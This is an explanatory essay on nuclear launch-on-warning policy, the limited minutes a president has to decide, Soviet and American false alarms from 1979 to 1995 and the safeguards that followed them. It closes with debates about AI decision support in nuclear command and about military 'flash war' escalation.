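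A 1981 Pentagon report examined a submarine-launched missile attack on the US command system. Commanders would have had 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and warheads hitting their command posts and communications. No combination of equipment and procedures would have let them assess the attack, decide how to respond and give the order in that time, even with US forces already on high alert.

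Estimates of the president's time vary:

- **Three to seven minutes**, for President Carter during a false alarm, according to Burr.
- **At most ten minutes**, in Blair's estimate for The Japan Times' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017).
- **At most twelve minutes, and probably closer to six**, according to a presentation by Blair.
- **At most twelve minutes**, according to NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

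Several of these figures come from Blair, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are right. The government's own timings are secret. An unclassified study for Congress, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), gives the time a president would have only as "a limited number of minutes".

The time must also cover gathering and consulting advisers. About a dozen senior advisers and commanders should join the call, but Blair writes that some fail to join in time, in both exercises and real alerts. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

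The missiles stay in their silos unless the president orders a launch. This is management by consent, the opposite of a Patriot battery in automatic mode. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to launch or keep gathering information. They also reject the usual picture of a conveyor belt from warning to launch, because leaders can go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering responses. That is hard in seven minutes, but most nuclear crises would allow more time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in other scenarios.

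### Why missiles in silos created the hurry

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that protects a missile from anything but a very close nuclear explosion. Silos cannot move, so an enemy knows where they are. They became vulnerable when warheads grew accurate enough to land close by and a single missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. This hypothetical case illustrates why putting many warheads on one missile favours whoever fires first. The victim can avoid losing its missiles by launching them before the attacker's warheads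 arrive.

In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran US official and arms negotiator, feared that the Soviet Union would put several warheads on its large SS-9 missile. He saw three possible responses: build a force that could strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but thought the United States might be forced into it.

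The two sides competed over accuracy and numbers of warheads more than over reaction time. Each gained by being able to threaten the other's silos, whatever the other did, and this left both with less time to wait before deciding whether to launch. This resembles the payoff table for automation, except that governments made these choices years before any alarm. They could also have chosen differently, as Nitze's third response shows. Physics fixed the flight time at about half an hour, but governments needed to fire within it because they kept important weapons where an enemy could hit them.

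### How the option entered the US war plan

Records collected by the National Security Archive show that officials argued about launch on warning for two decades before it became a formal option. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising Eisenhower, described how infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. A new radar network in the early 1960s was expected to give 15 minutes' notice. The National Security Council's planners thought this was hardly enough time to assess an attack, decide and pass on the order, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that it was enough.

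McNamara thought launch on warning was possible but did not want it. A witness later recalled that when an Air Force general used it to justify buying warning satellites, McNamara replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Meanwhile, the equipment was becoming faster. In October 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds.

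Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, feared that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to stop American missiles from taking off. By 1968 its planners considered firing on warning the best military answer. They judged the policy "politically unacceptable" but expected objections to fade as warning systems improved. Satellites that could detect launches came into service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, several years before the war plan listed it as an option.

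A Pentagon study in 1978 recognised that the option might help deter an attack, but rejected it as a way of protecting the missiles. The study accepted that a president was capable of ordering retaliation in minutes, but concluded that US policy should not put him in that position.

The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, at first with Minuteman missiles only. William Odom, an officer on the White House security staff, wanted it withdrawn because he thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a second wave. The option stayed in the plan and grew during the 1980s to include bombers and submarines.

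American officials also found it useful to keep the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted this in 1975. President Reagan's later directive said that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners unsure how it might respond.

George W. Bush criticised keeping missiles on high alert when he was a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither ended the practice as president. Burr notes that Congress passed laws, starting in 1996, that barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert on its own.

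### The Soviet Union, Russia and China

Much less is known about Soviet practice. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners of the late 1960s and early 1970s considered pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation after an attack. They doubted that pre-emption could work, because American forces were too spread out to destroy in one blow. At first, their warning systems were too poor to support launch on warning.

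In 1977 US intelligence reported that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to fire in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, denied in 2019 that the Soviet Union had such a posture. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that, at the arsenal's peak, thousands of Soviet warheads were on alert and ready for use at short notice. This readiness does not show whether leaders planned to launch on warning, because a missile that can survive an attack also needs to launch quickly once the order comes.

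Russia's more recent statements are clearer. The National Security Archive reads President Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia plans to counterattack on warning. Russia's published deterrence policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The policy permits launch on warning but does not commit Russia to it. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes a 2010 debate among Russian officials over pre-emption, which some senior figures wanted as a counter to American long-range conventional weapons.

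China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. Since 2020 the Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launch on warning, with more missiles in silos and better sensors. This is a rival's assessment, and China publishes little that could confirm it. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out this shift, because launch on warning is meant to follow an enemy's launch.

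The United States can still launch on warning. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the president's authority to use nuclear weapons as exclusive. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that artificial intelligence must not replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Shanahan, a retired US general, welcomes the agreement but notes that it is not binding. The agreement also doesn't give the person making the decision any more time.

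### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff, told *Wired* that Perimeter entered service in 1985. He said it was meant to let the country strike back even if an American attack had wiped out its government.

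Yarynich described the system as working in five steps:

1. In a crisis, senior leaders or commanders switched it on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Equipment checked whether communications with the General Staff still worked.
4. If it found explosions and no working link, the system passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decided to fire, special rockets flew across the country and radioed the launch order to the surviving missiles.

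The system automatically searched for explosions, checked communications, transferred authority and broadcast the order. People switched it on, and a crew made the final decision.

The popular account of Perimeter leaves out the crew. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith describes a system controlled by a computer that waits for evidence of an attack. He also describes a test on 13 November 1984, in which one missile took off from Kapustin Yar and an intercontinental missile followed from another site about forty minutes later. Such a test can show that a rocket could relay a launch order, but not whether a person or a computer would have given the order in a war. The account that includes a crew is better supported because it comes from an officer with direct knowledge of Soviet command systems, though much of it still depends on the word of a few such people. Claims that Russia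 has kept Perimeter running and upgraded it are harder to check.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader with an ambiguous warning might otherwise have feared that waiting would leave nobody alive to order a reply. He could instead switch the system on and wait. The crew would have no reason to fire if the warning was false and no warheads landed, but they could still launch a reply after his death if it was true.

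This reasoning holds for the leader, provided he trusted the system. It applies less well to the crew, who would have to decide in a sealed bunker, cut off from the General Staff. They might not know who had attacked, how large the attack was or whether the war had already ended. Secrecy also limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, since a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know it exists, and Perimeter became publicly known only in 1993.

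### Giving commanders authority in advance

The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating authority to other people. Eisenhower's instructions of 1959 allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made the president unreachable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept these instructions. It is unclear how many commanders had this authority. The Clinton White House declined to comment on whether any of it remained, though other sources said some did.

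Delegating authority in advance makes it less urgent for a president to decide before communications fail. But it also allows more people to start or widen a nuclear war, perhaps when only communications have failed. A person still makes the decision, but the president has settled in peacetime who that will be.

### The dispute over keeping the option

Chambers and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, argue that the ability to launch on warning makes a disarming attack less attractive. Russia could not be confident of destroying American land-based missiles in their silos, and it would have to consider that a president with only minutes to choose a response might order a very large one. Harold Brown, a US arms negotiator who later became defense secretary, similarly argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky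 and unattractive".

Critics reply that firing the land-based missiles early adds little to the threat of retaliation, because an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face missiles from submarines at sea. Chambers and colleagues agree that submarines on patrol are highly survivable and that Russia almost certainly could not destroy most US nuclear forces. They also say that US policy has long been not to rely on launch on warning. These concessions weaken their case for launch on warning, because its remaining value lies mainly in the uncertainty it creates for an attacker.

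That uncertainty has some value, but the threat is credible only if the missiles, crews and procedures are ready to fire within minutes, and that readiness also makes a mistaken launch possible. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest scenario, since a malfunction or provocation could set off a catastrophe. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch in response to a non-existent attack extremely unlikely, because staff have caught every past false warning before it required a presidential decision. They worry more about misjudgments during a real war, when leaders might misread an enemy's purpose or the effects of their own strike.

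Suppose that giving up the option to launch on warning would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If an accidental war would be just as bad, the option is worth keeping only if it raises the yearly chance of accidental war by less than 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But someone who thinks submarines already deter an attack almost completely should put the option's benefit close to zero, and then even a very small risk of accidental war outweighs it.

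Shanahan warns that systems able to find submarines reliably would undermine confidence in retaliation and could encourage a first strike. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat of that kind. If one appeared, launching early would look more valuable, but so would other ways of protecting the force, such as road-mobile missiles.

There are several ways to give up the option:

- **A change of policy.** A president could rule out launch on warning and leave the missiles as they are. Dvorkin (2015) proposed that the Russian and American presidents both renounce it. Neither could easily verify the other's promise, but a state with survivable forces would lose little if the other side broke it.
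- **Physical delays.** Engineers could alter the missiles so that they took hours or days to prepare. The Pentagon rejected this in 2010, because in a crisis an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. This objection carries less weight if submarines stay ready throughout.
- **No missiles in silos.** The strategists in The Japan Times' report wanted to scrap land-based missiles altogether. Chambers and colleagues object that an attacker now has to hit hundreds of silos spread over a huge area. Without them, it would have far fewer targets on land and could concentrate on finding the submarines.

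Chambers and colleagues would keep the option to launch under attack but reduce the pressure to use it. They recommend better-prepared advisers, communications that survive an attack, and earlier warning. These measures would help in any crisis, and a president confident of being able to retaliate later would have less reason to hurry. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile to give the president more time, but chose to replace Minuteman without a new basing system. Chambers and colleagues relied largely on interviews with current and former officials, many of whom had worked within the existing system. The House of Representatives had asked for a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate changed the question to how to increase decision time.

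### Why the choice stayed with people

Trading firms automated because an order that arrives a few microseconds late earns nothing, but a nuclear reply can arrive late and still inflict the threatened damage. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers based in the United States attack 8 to 12 hours after the launch. Only the missiles in silos have to launch within half an hour.

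Removing the president from the decision would therefore save at most about seven minutes, and only for one part of the force. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war, and few leaders could believe the added speed was worth that risk.

Competition has still narrowed what the president decides. Planners choose the targets and write the options in peacetime, and a president with seven minutes would mostly have to pick an option or refuse.

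## Nuclear false alarms and the safeguards that followed

A president with seven minutes to decide has to trust the warning. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers dealt with at least four serious false alarms of attack. The records partly support the common claim that human judgment prevented a nuclear war, but in the two American alarms, and probably the one set off by a Norwegian rocket, people recognised the alarm as false in large part because sensors showed no attack.

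### How American officers sorted the warnings

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command based inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, used satellites to detect launches and ground radars to pick up the missiles some minutes later. It analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a backup centre in Maryland.

When something looked like a launch, officers at these four command posts held a conference call. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the calls from January 1979 to June 1980.

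| Type of conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

Officers were therefore checking a possible threat about twice a week. They had never held a missile attack conference.

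### Training data on a live system, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the display had the unmistakable signs of an all-out strike, and a local fault seemed unlikely because it appeared in several places.

The attack was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software on its warning computers when simulated data somehow passed into the regular display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but nobody could later reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

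*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official account, most of it written by the defense secretary, Harold Brown. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed features that a real attack could not have had. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers on the threat assessment call judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

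By then at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that launch crews for Minuteman missiles had received a preliminary warning. The arms control advocate Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Although Brown wanted to reassure the president, he wrote his memo within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the military's own records, so it is probably the better source on this point.

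### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

The next serious computer failure began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Less than 2 | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
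| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The numbers came from test messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff had no display of the outgoing messages.

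Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts had different figures. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed, which officers there had good reason to doubt because the building was undamaged.

The incident still took half an hour to end, about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference had its own checklist, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of it, after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

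Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find it. A software change meant to catch the error did not work in time, and bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command's alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that the alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference.

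A well-known story about the 1979 alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Forden puts that month's alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The numbers also fit the June alarm better, since its false counts of 200 submarine-launched and 2,020 land-based missiles add up to 2,220. If the story is accurate, the White House received the figures before it heard of the duty officers' doubts.

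### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that missiles had left their silos in the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the warning satellites. Relations between the two countries were unusually tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

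Soviet satellites watched the missile fields at a glancing angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximised the sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellite system was new, and its designers may never have seen this effect.

Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with The Washington Post. He knew the system had flaws, and he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) adds that ground radars had detected nothing.

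The empty radar screens were weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem. According to the Russian site armscontrol.ru, Soviet radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and the new satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Radar would therefore detect missiles only about 15 minutes after launch, so the screens would also have been empty five minutes into a real attack. Petrov had to judge the alarm before an independent sensor could check it, and he later called his decision a gut feeling.

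Sources disagree about what Petrov did next. Forden says he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, while Peace Magazine says it had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Both accounts could be partly right if the computer sent the alarm and Petrov then declined to confirm it.

Petrov had to decide what to report, but he had no authority to launch anything. The command centres of the warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and then the political leaders, stood between him and a launch order. If he had confirmed the attack, they would still have had to believe him, choose a response and send the order. About ten minutes later, the radars would have failed to find any missiles.

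Analysts disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have waited that long. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture, its leaders would at most have prepared their forces to retaliate. Forden thinks that a false report of hundreds of missiles, instead of five, might have led to a mistaken launch. Petrov reduced the danger by giving his superiors a correct assessment when they had little other information, though nobody can measure by how much.

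### A research rocket off Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw it rise, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

The radar was working correctly, but the crew misidentified what it had detected. Forden says the rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile, which might explode high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger attack. The scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but the alarm still occurred.

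The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. According to the Nuclear Museum, he said the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time, contacted the Defence Ministry and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. The case let him talk to his commanders and see the warning data. According to some American accounts collected by the website Russia Matters, the Russians realised within minutes that the rocket was harmless. The public record does not show who reached that conclusion first.

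Two things contradicted the alarm. The rocket flew away from Russia, and Russian satellites, which still monitored the American missile fields around the clock, would have shown no launches there. The satellites could not rule out a single missile from a submarine near Norway, but they could show that no large attack was following it.

Forden's claim that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack is stronger than his evidence supports, because he is also fairly confident that Yeltsin's screen showed no attack. Podvig thinks the danger has been seriously exaggerated. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Yeltsin's use of the nuclear briefcase shows that the alarm reached the person who could order a launch, but not that he considered ordering one.

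### How much people did

The London research institute Chatham House uses the alarms of 1983 and 1995 as case studies in human judgment. After the failures of 1979 and 1980, Brown also told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. American officers responded well in both years, but their task was easier than Petrov's because they could check the computer's figures against working sensors that showed nothing. Unlike the crew of USS Vincennes, they also weren't fighting gunboats at the same time.

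Independent sensors help less when the missiles are real, because satellites and radars can agree that a missile is in flight while officers still need to know where it is going. On the night of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Bomber crews raised their readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. According to a White House account published by the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, after officers determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

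Getting used to false alarms is also dangerous. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had recognised the random numbers on 3 June could have dealt with a genuine attack that arrived during the confusion.

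### Why survival does not give the odds

All four alarms ended without a launch, but four cases are far too few to show that the risk in each was small. If each alarm had a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Even at a 50% risk per alarm, it would be about 6%.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If each alarm had a 10% chance of starting a war in 1,000 worlds and a 0.1% chance in another 1,000, about 656 of the first group and 996 of the second would get through four alarms without war. Historians in all of these surviving worlds would find the same record of four alarms and no war. In the other worlds, few people might be left to write the history. The absence of war is therefore very weak evidence about how likely each alarm was to start one.

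Counting smaller alarms as well does not solve this. Most of the 147 possible threats of 1979 and early 1980 never came near a decision to launch, so it would be misleading to count them as 147 successes. The count is also incomplete. According to NORAD's representatives, computers and communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of this before June 1980. A six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 stayed out of public view for decades. Soviet records are much thinner.

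Past alarms also happened to come one at a time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied them, argues that they could have ended worse if a false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous. In 1980, for example, if the chip had failed on the March night when real Soviet missiles were in the air, the satellites would have confirmed part of the false attack.

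### What the safeguards changed

Several safeguards make a mistaken launch less likely, but few give a leader more time.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites | Leaders learn of a launch sooner than from radar | Up to about 15 minutes |
| Confirmation by radar as well | A fault in one kind of sensor conflicts with the other | None, and waiting for radar uses time |
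| Separate test computers and new message formats | The faults of 1979 and 1980 should not recur | None |
| Hotline and agreed messages | Governments can ask about an unexplained event | None |
| 1994 agreement on targeting | A missile fired by accident should not fly to the other country | None |
| Taking missiles off alert (proposed) | Crews cannot launch at once, even if ordered to | Hours or days |

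Satellites and radars work best together. The satellites gave Soviet leaders more time, but they also produced the 1983 false alarm, which only radar could have independently corrected. Afterwards the Soviet Union apparently placed satellites in a different orbit, so that at least one would have a view free of reflected sunlight. The United States had relied on two kinds of sensor for many years before 1979, and using both is the safeguard with the best record in these cases.

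NORAD also fixed the specific faults. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a $16 million centre for testing software away from the live system. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines and gave its staff a display of every outgoing message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's figures against the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their bombers. This check made a hasty response less likely but left the bombers less time to escape.

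GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued despite these repairs. Its auditors also told Congress that year that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents. Hart and Goldwater, however, had called the decision to start the bombers' engines prudent. Both views are reasonable, because a bomber crew can switch its engines off, but the other side may notice the preparations and begin its own. When journalists asked Pentagon officials in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, one official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

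Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to notify each other about unidentified objects on their warning systems. A 1976 agreement, published by the National Security Archive, covered how to send such messages. However, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent his complaint about the November 1979 false alarm through his ambassador, five days after it happened. He called the mistake "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

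A hotline is most useful when a government has a harmless explanation and the other side is willing to believe it, but an attacker would offer a harmless explanation too. Forden makes a similar objection to a joint centre for sharing warning data, which the Clinton administration planned with Russia, because Russian leaders would not expect American officers to report an American attack.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries in normal times. This could save a city if a single missile were launched by accident. It would not help if a leader believed a false warning, because crews can quickly reload the wartime targets, and neither side can check the other's settings from outside. The agreement was already in force when the Norwegian rocket was launched.

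Only taking missiles off alert would remove the need to decide within minutes. If crews needed hours to prepare a missile, a president who believed a false alarm would learn it was false before he could launch, because no warheads would have landed. In a crisis the two sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, but this would take hours instead of minutes. Inspectors could also check a physical change to the missiles, such as storing a part somewhere else, more easily than a change of target.

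### AI in warning and command

The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, and military leaders want AI to help people make sense of the data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. In practice this means decision-support software, which ranks, recommends or drafts options for a person to approve. It could help identify a launch, predict where a missile will land or prepare a president's briefing. Governments reveal little about which of these tasks AI already performs.

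American commitments to human control differ in what they cover.

- **The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review**, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. A later president can replace the policy without asking Congress.
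- **The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024** concerns human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that tell a leader an attack is under way.
- **The US defence act for 2025**, which became law in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A bill introduced in 2023 went further and would have barred spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it as a separate law.

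Another country would struggle to verify any of these promises. Inspectors can count missiles, but to learn how a state's software reaches a recommendation, they would need access to some of its most secret code, which engineers could change after the inspection. Having a person at the final step would prove little, since that person might approve whatever appears on the screen. But a state whose submarines can retaliate later gives up little by keeping its own promise, even if its rival cheats.

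People who expect AI to lengthen deliberation point to the work that comes before a president's decision. If software cut the ten minutes of assessment and briefing in Blair's timetable to six, the president would have eleven minutes to discuss the options instead of seven. But the ground radars would not confirm the attack any sooner, because warheads have to come into their view first. The president would therefore spend part of those eleven minutes without the evidence that exposed earlier false alarms.

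Others fear that the saved minutes would be lost. Commanders might expect an earlier decision once a recommendation was ready, or a rival might shorten its own procedures because it believed the United States could now respond faster. A recommendation stated with confidence could also discourage questions. No one knows which of these effects would be larger. The answer depends partly on procedural rules, such as whether a president may act before radar confirmation, and governments could set those rules without new technology.

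Even a highly accurate warning program could produce far more false alarms than true ones, because real attacks are so rare. Officers assessed 78 possible threats to North America in 1979. Suppose a program wrongly called such an event an attack only once in 1,000 times, and never missed a real attack. With 78 events a year, it would report a false attack about once every 13 years. If the yearly chance of a real attack were one in 1,000, the program would produce about 78 false reports for every true one. These error and attack rates are invented. Developers could not measure the program's performance against a real nuclear attack in advance, so they would have to rely on test launches, past false alarms and simulations.

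AI could also weaken the safeguard that worked best in 1979 and 1980, which was comparing the computer's warnings with the sensors' own signals. In June 1980 both appeared on the same boards, so officers could see that the computer was reporting missiles that no sensor had detected. A program that combined satellite and radar data into a single estimate might hide such a conflict, especially if the same fault affected both the estimate and its explanation. Sending the original signals to a separate display without passing them through the AI would let officers continue to make the comparison, provided they had enough time.

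## Military AI and the argument about a "flash war"

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons has a few minutes. Some analysts fear that in a future conventional war people would have no time, because each side's automated forces would react to the other's before anyone could intervene. They call this a flash war, after the Flash Crash of 2010.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done most to spread the argument. A short version appears in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the Washington research group where he works, and a longer one in his interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. It has four premises:

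1. Forces that let machines decide react faster than forces that wait for people, and beat them.
2. Rivals then have to automate too, even if they would rather not.
3. Opposing automated systems interact in ways that neither side can predict.
4. No referee can halt a war for both sides.

If all four hold, machines could escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it. The machines must also have authority to take actions that widen a war, a condition the short version leaves out. A gun that can only fire at missiles within two miles of its ship might hit a friendly aircraft by mistake, but it can't bomb an airfield in return.

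### Bad decisions made faster

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who championed AI in the military, turned the first two premises into a question. He asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their machines make decisions that are bad but faster. Work was granting that the machines have worse judgment and asking whether they might win anyway.

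Whether a faster weapon beats a more accurate one depends on the kind of encounter. In a hypothetical duel, two drones meet and the first correct shot ends the fight. Side A's drone fires by itself after 2 seconds and picks the right target 70% of the time. Side B's drone waits 20 seconds for an operator, who is right 90% of the time. If each gets one shot, A wins 70% of the duels and B wins 27%, because B gets to fire only in the 30% that A gets wrong. Against a bunker, which can't shoot back or move, B does better because it hits 90% of the time and A hits 70%. Some of A's wrong shots may also hit its own side, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

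The first premise holds where the first correct shot decides the outcome. Missile defence comes closest to this, though Scharre notes that armed forces have seldom used its automatic modes in combat. Much other fighting is slower. He says the US Army needs hours to turn a satellite image into a target for its artillery and wants to cut that to minutes. Ten minutes would still give someone time to look at the image.

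### Drones that lose their pilots

Some drones now finish an attack without a person, often to cope with lost radio contact rather than to gain speed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an exploding drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find, choose and attack a target by itself where jamming blocks its radio. In June 2025, Ukraine flew small drones against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and software could keep a drone on course if it lost the signal.

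Jamming cuts the operator's link to a drone however much time the drone has to act. Ukraine and Russia also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator connected despite jamming. The cable preserves the operator's control without allowing more time for decisions, so the operator of a jammed drone loses control because of the broken link rather than the speed of combat.

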